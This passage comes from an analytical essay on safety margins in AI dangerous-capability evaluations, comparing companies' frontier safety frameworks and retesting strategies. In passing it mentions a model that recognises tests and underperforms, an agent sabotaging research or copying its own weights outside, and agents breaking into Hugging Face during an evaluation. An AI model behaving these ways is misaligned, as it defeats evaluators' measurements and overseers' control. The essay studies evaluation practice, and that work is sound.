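Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, provides a formula for how much a better procedure is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that an attempt to elicit harm succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the risk is acceptable. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

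((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n.

Suppose testers start with even odds that a model has a dangerous ability, and their procedure never gives a false positive. If ordinary prompting would find the ability 30% of the time when it is present, one failed campaign lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 41%. If using a helpful-only model and fine-tuning raises the detection rate to 90%, one failed campaign lowers the probability to 9%. Testers would need seven failed campaigns with ordinary prompting to do as well, and those campaigns would have to be independent, which they are not if the team keeps missing the same trick.

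A procedure that often succeeds may still provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one procedure succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, while another succeeds with 90% and 10%. Five failures of the first provide slightly less evidence than a single failure of the second. Testers should therefore try their methods on models known to lack the ability as well as on models known to have it.

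Kaur also calculates where larger benchmarks stop helping. Testers may want to distinguish a harm rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a harmful answer cannot halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one. Many more prompts also help little if a model recognises tests and underperforms throughout, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

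### Acting after release and before it

If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen its filters, restrict access or withdraw it. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for replacing such a model with a less capable one if temporary measures were not enough. A developer can do none of this once the weights are public, so the margin has to last as long as the model remains useful to an attacker, not only until the developer can test again and respond. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that even withdrawing a hosted model only stops outsiders from misusing it through the company's service, and someone could still steal the weights.

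METR considers testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. Crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. A margin that a company first applies at release cannot prevent earlier harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, which supports METR's argument.

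At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. It also recommends forecasting a model's capabilities before training, securing the weights of existing models before building stronger ones, and publishing how the company will decide whether to continue. A company could do all this and still use a margin, applying the clearance rule before internal use, with thresholds suited to that setting, and again before release.

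METR has since broadened its own work in a similar direction. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for risk assessments that draw on real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from companies, as well as capability tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, likewise calls for "careful, through-life consideration" of what a system can do. Real-world evidence is especially useful for checking a margin because it includes the efforts of users whom the testers could not imitate.

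### What companies' frameworks commit to

In METR's December 2025 survey of twelve published policies, seven companies commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The commitments differ in strength. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning, groups of agents and whichever tools most improve performance, with effort scaled to the resources of the attackers the company anticipates. Google DeepMind states that it will "seek to equip" a model with appropriate aids.

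In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the same twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria, one of which concerns gains after testing. To do well on it, a framework must explain how the company includes post-training enhancements in its measurements, or state the size of its margin for enhancements that arrive later. The company should justify that size with forecasts based on past progress. It should also account for reasoning models, which can gain more from extra computation when they answer.

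A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 50% if it addresses it moderately well but with important gaps. Higher scores require substantial detail. One researcher gave the initial scores for this part, and two others reviewed them for consistency. Two related criteria in the table cover whether a company's elicitation matches what attackers could do and how often the company tests.

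| Company | Gains after testing | Elicitation | Frequency of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

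The median score on accounting for capability gains after testing is 5%. Microsoft scored 50% for promising to retest models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic also scored 50%, for taking widely accessible enhancements into account. Google DeepMind scored 25% for mentioning a safety buffer and capability improvements after the assessment. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements Google DeepMind had considered and what forecasts supported the size of the buffer.

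The frequency scores may be more worrying. Seven companies scored 10% or less on frequency, and a limit on gains "until the next test" means little if nobody knows when that will be. METR found rules on timing in nine policies, but it counted events that trigger a test as timing rules. OpenAI's examples of such events include a new frontier model and a major change in how people can use an existing one, such as access to fine-tuning. They don't include a new scaffold built by an outsider, although it could raise the model's capabilities just as much.

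Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies had published, so a company with careful private forecasts could score zero. They also assessed only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could get full marks for a well-documented margin that later proved too small. SaferAI's own forecast varies tenfold, so even a thorough justification of this kind would leave a lot of doubt.

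The scores also involve judgment. Stelling and colleagues report that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and they give xAI 0% on that criterion. But METR quotes such a standard from xAI's framework, which says a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. They may have given xAI zero because the criterion requires such a figure at every capability threshold, but they could easily have defended giving 10% for a minimal reference.

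The overall ratings, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, are almost useless for judging margins because the criterion on gains after testing carries only 0.75% of the total weight. A company that raised its score on that criterion from zero to full marks would gain less than one percentage point overall. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, but G42's score of zero on this criterion shows no sign of favouritism.

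Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 100% for frequency, for example, is based on the fourfold and six-month triggers that the company dropped in February 2026.

### The case for a modest margin

A developer could reasonably object that these criticisms would make any margin look too small. Wider margins also flag more harmless models. Suppose 100 models come up for testing, and 5 of them will become dangerous before the next test. A narrow margin flags 4 of the 5, along with 10 harmless models. A wide margin flags all 5, along with 40 harmless models. If each flag leads to strict safeguards, the wide margin catches one more dangerous model but restricts 30 more harmless ones.

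Those restrictions affect people with good reasons to use a model. GPT-6 Astra's default safeguards blocked nearly all the tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a software flaw, which is also part of a defender's job. Restricting 30 harmless models may still be justified if it also restricts one that could help start a pandemic, but it probably isn't justified for less serious risks.

A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If a model gains 2 points a month from better tools, a developer that tests once a year needs 24 points to cover later gains, and one that tests every three months needs 6. Measurement error does not shrink in the same way. If it requires another 10 points, the total margins are 34 and 16 points, so testing four times as often cuts the margin by about half.

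An early warning also does not have to be exact if it leads only to more testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which developers start with cheap benchmarks, use bottleneck assessments for models that the benchmarks cannot rule out as dangerous, and save full simulations for models with no identifiable bottleneck left. They can also add precautionary safeguards along the way. In the example of 100 models, each of the 40 false alarms might then lead to a couple of weeks of testing. The first test should err on the side of flagging too many models, because developers can correct a false alarm with later tests but will not further test a model that the first test cleared.

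This is a good defence of a modest margin for a hosted model that the company keeps testing. It does not help a company that tests once and never revisits the result, or one that publishes the weights.

### Alternatives to relying on one margin

Developers have several ways to make up for a margin that may be wrong. These address different problems, and most work much better for a hosted model.

| Approach | What it helps with | What remains | Use once weights are public |
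|---|---|---|---|
| A wider margin | Larger gains than expected | Its size is still a guess, and it restricts harmless models | Useful if set before release |
| More frequent tests | Gains that build up gradually | Measurement error and sudden gains | Can warn people, but cannot recall copies |
| A new test when tools change | Sudden gains from a known tool | Someone has to notice the tool | Can warn people, but cannot recall copies |
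| Checking old forecasts | Margins that are regularly too small | Few results, which arrive late | Can improve the next model's margin |
| Assuming the model has crossed the threshold | Doubt about the score and later gains | The safeguards have to work | Little, since users can remove many safeguards |

Retesting when tools change is probably the best use of a limited testing budget, because that is when a jump in capability is most likely. A company could keep a small set of bottleneck tests ready and run them whenever a popular new scaffold or scientific tool appears. Someone would have to watch what outsiders are building. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their monitoring of changes outside the model, including better scaffolds and cheaper elicitation, and only Google DeepMind (50%) and Meta (25%) scored above 10%.

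Checking old forecasts can expose a bad margin quickly but takes a long time to confirm a good one. Suppose a developer's margins held for all of its last four models. Margins that fail 30% of the time would produce four successes in a row 24% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its margins fail less than 5% of the time, the developer would need 59 successes in a row. No company is likely to collect that many results while its methods and models stay comparable. Companies could pool their results, but they would have to agree on how to measure a gain.

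The best way to handle uncertainty is to assume that the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they could not rule out dangerous biological abilities. The company then has to show that its safeguards are strong enough, but no company scored above 25% for evidence that its safeguards against misuse would meet the required standard. The company also needs a margin below the next threshold.

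A company that hosts its model can combine these approaches by applying safeguards early where they are ready, retesting when tools change, and using the results to correct its margin for the next threshold. A company that plans to publish weights has fewer options, because most of these methods work only if it can act on what it learns. It could host the model for six months first, compare its forecast with what users achieve, and fine-tune the model with the newest tools. If much of the margin is gone by then, the company can still decide not to publish.
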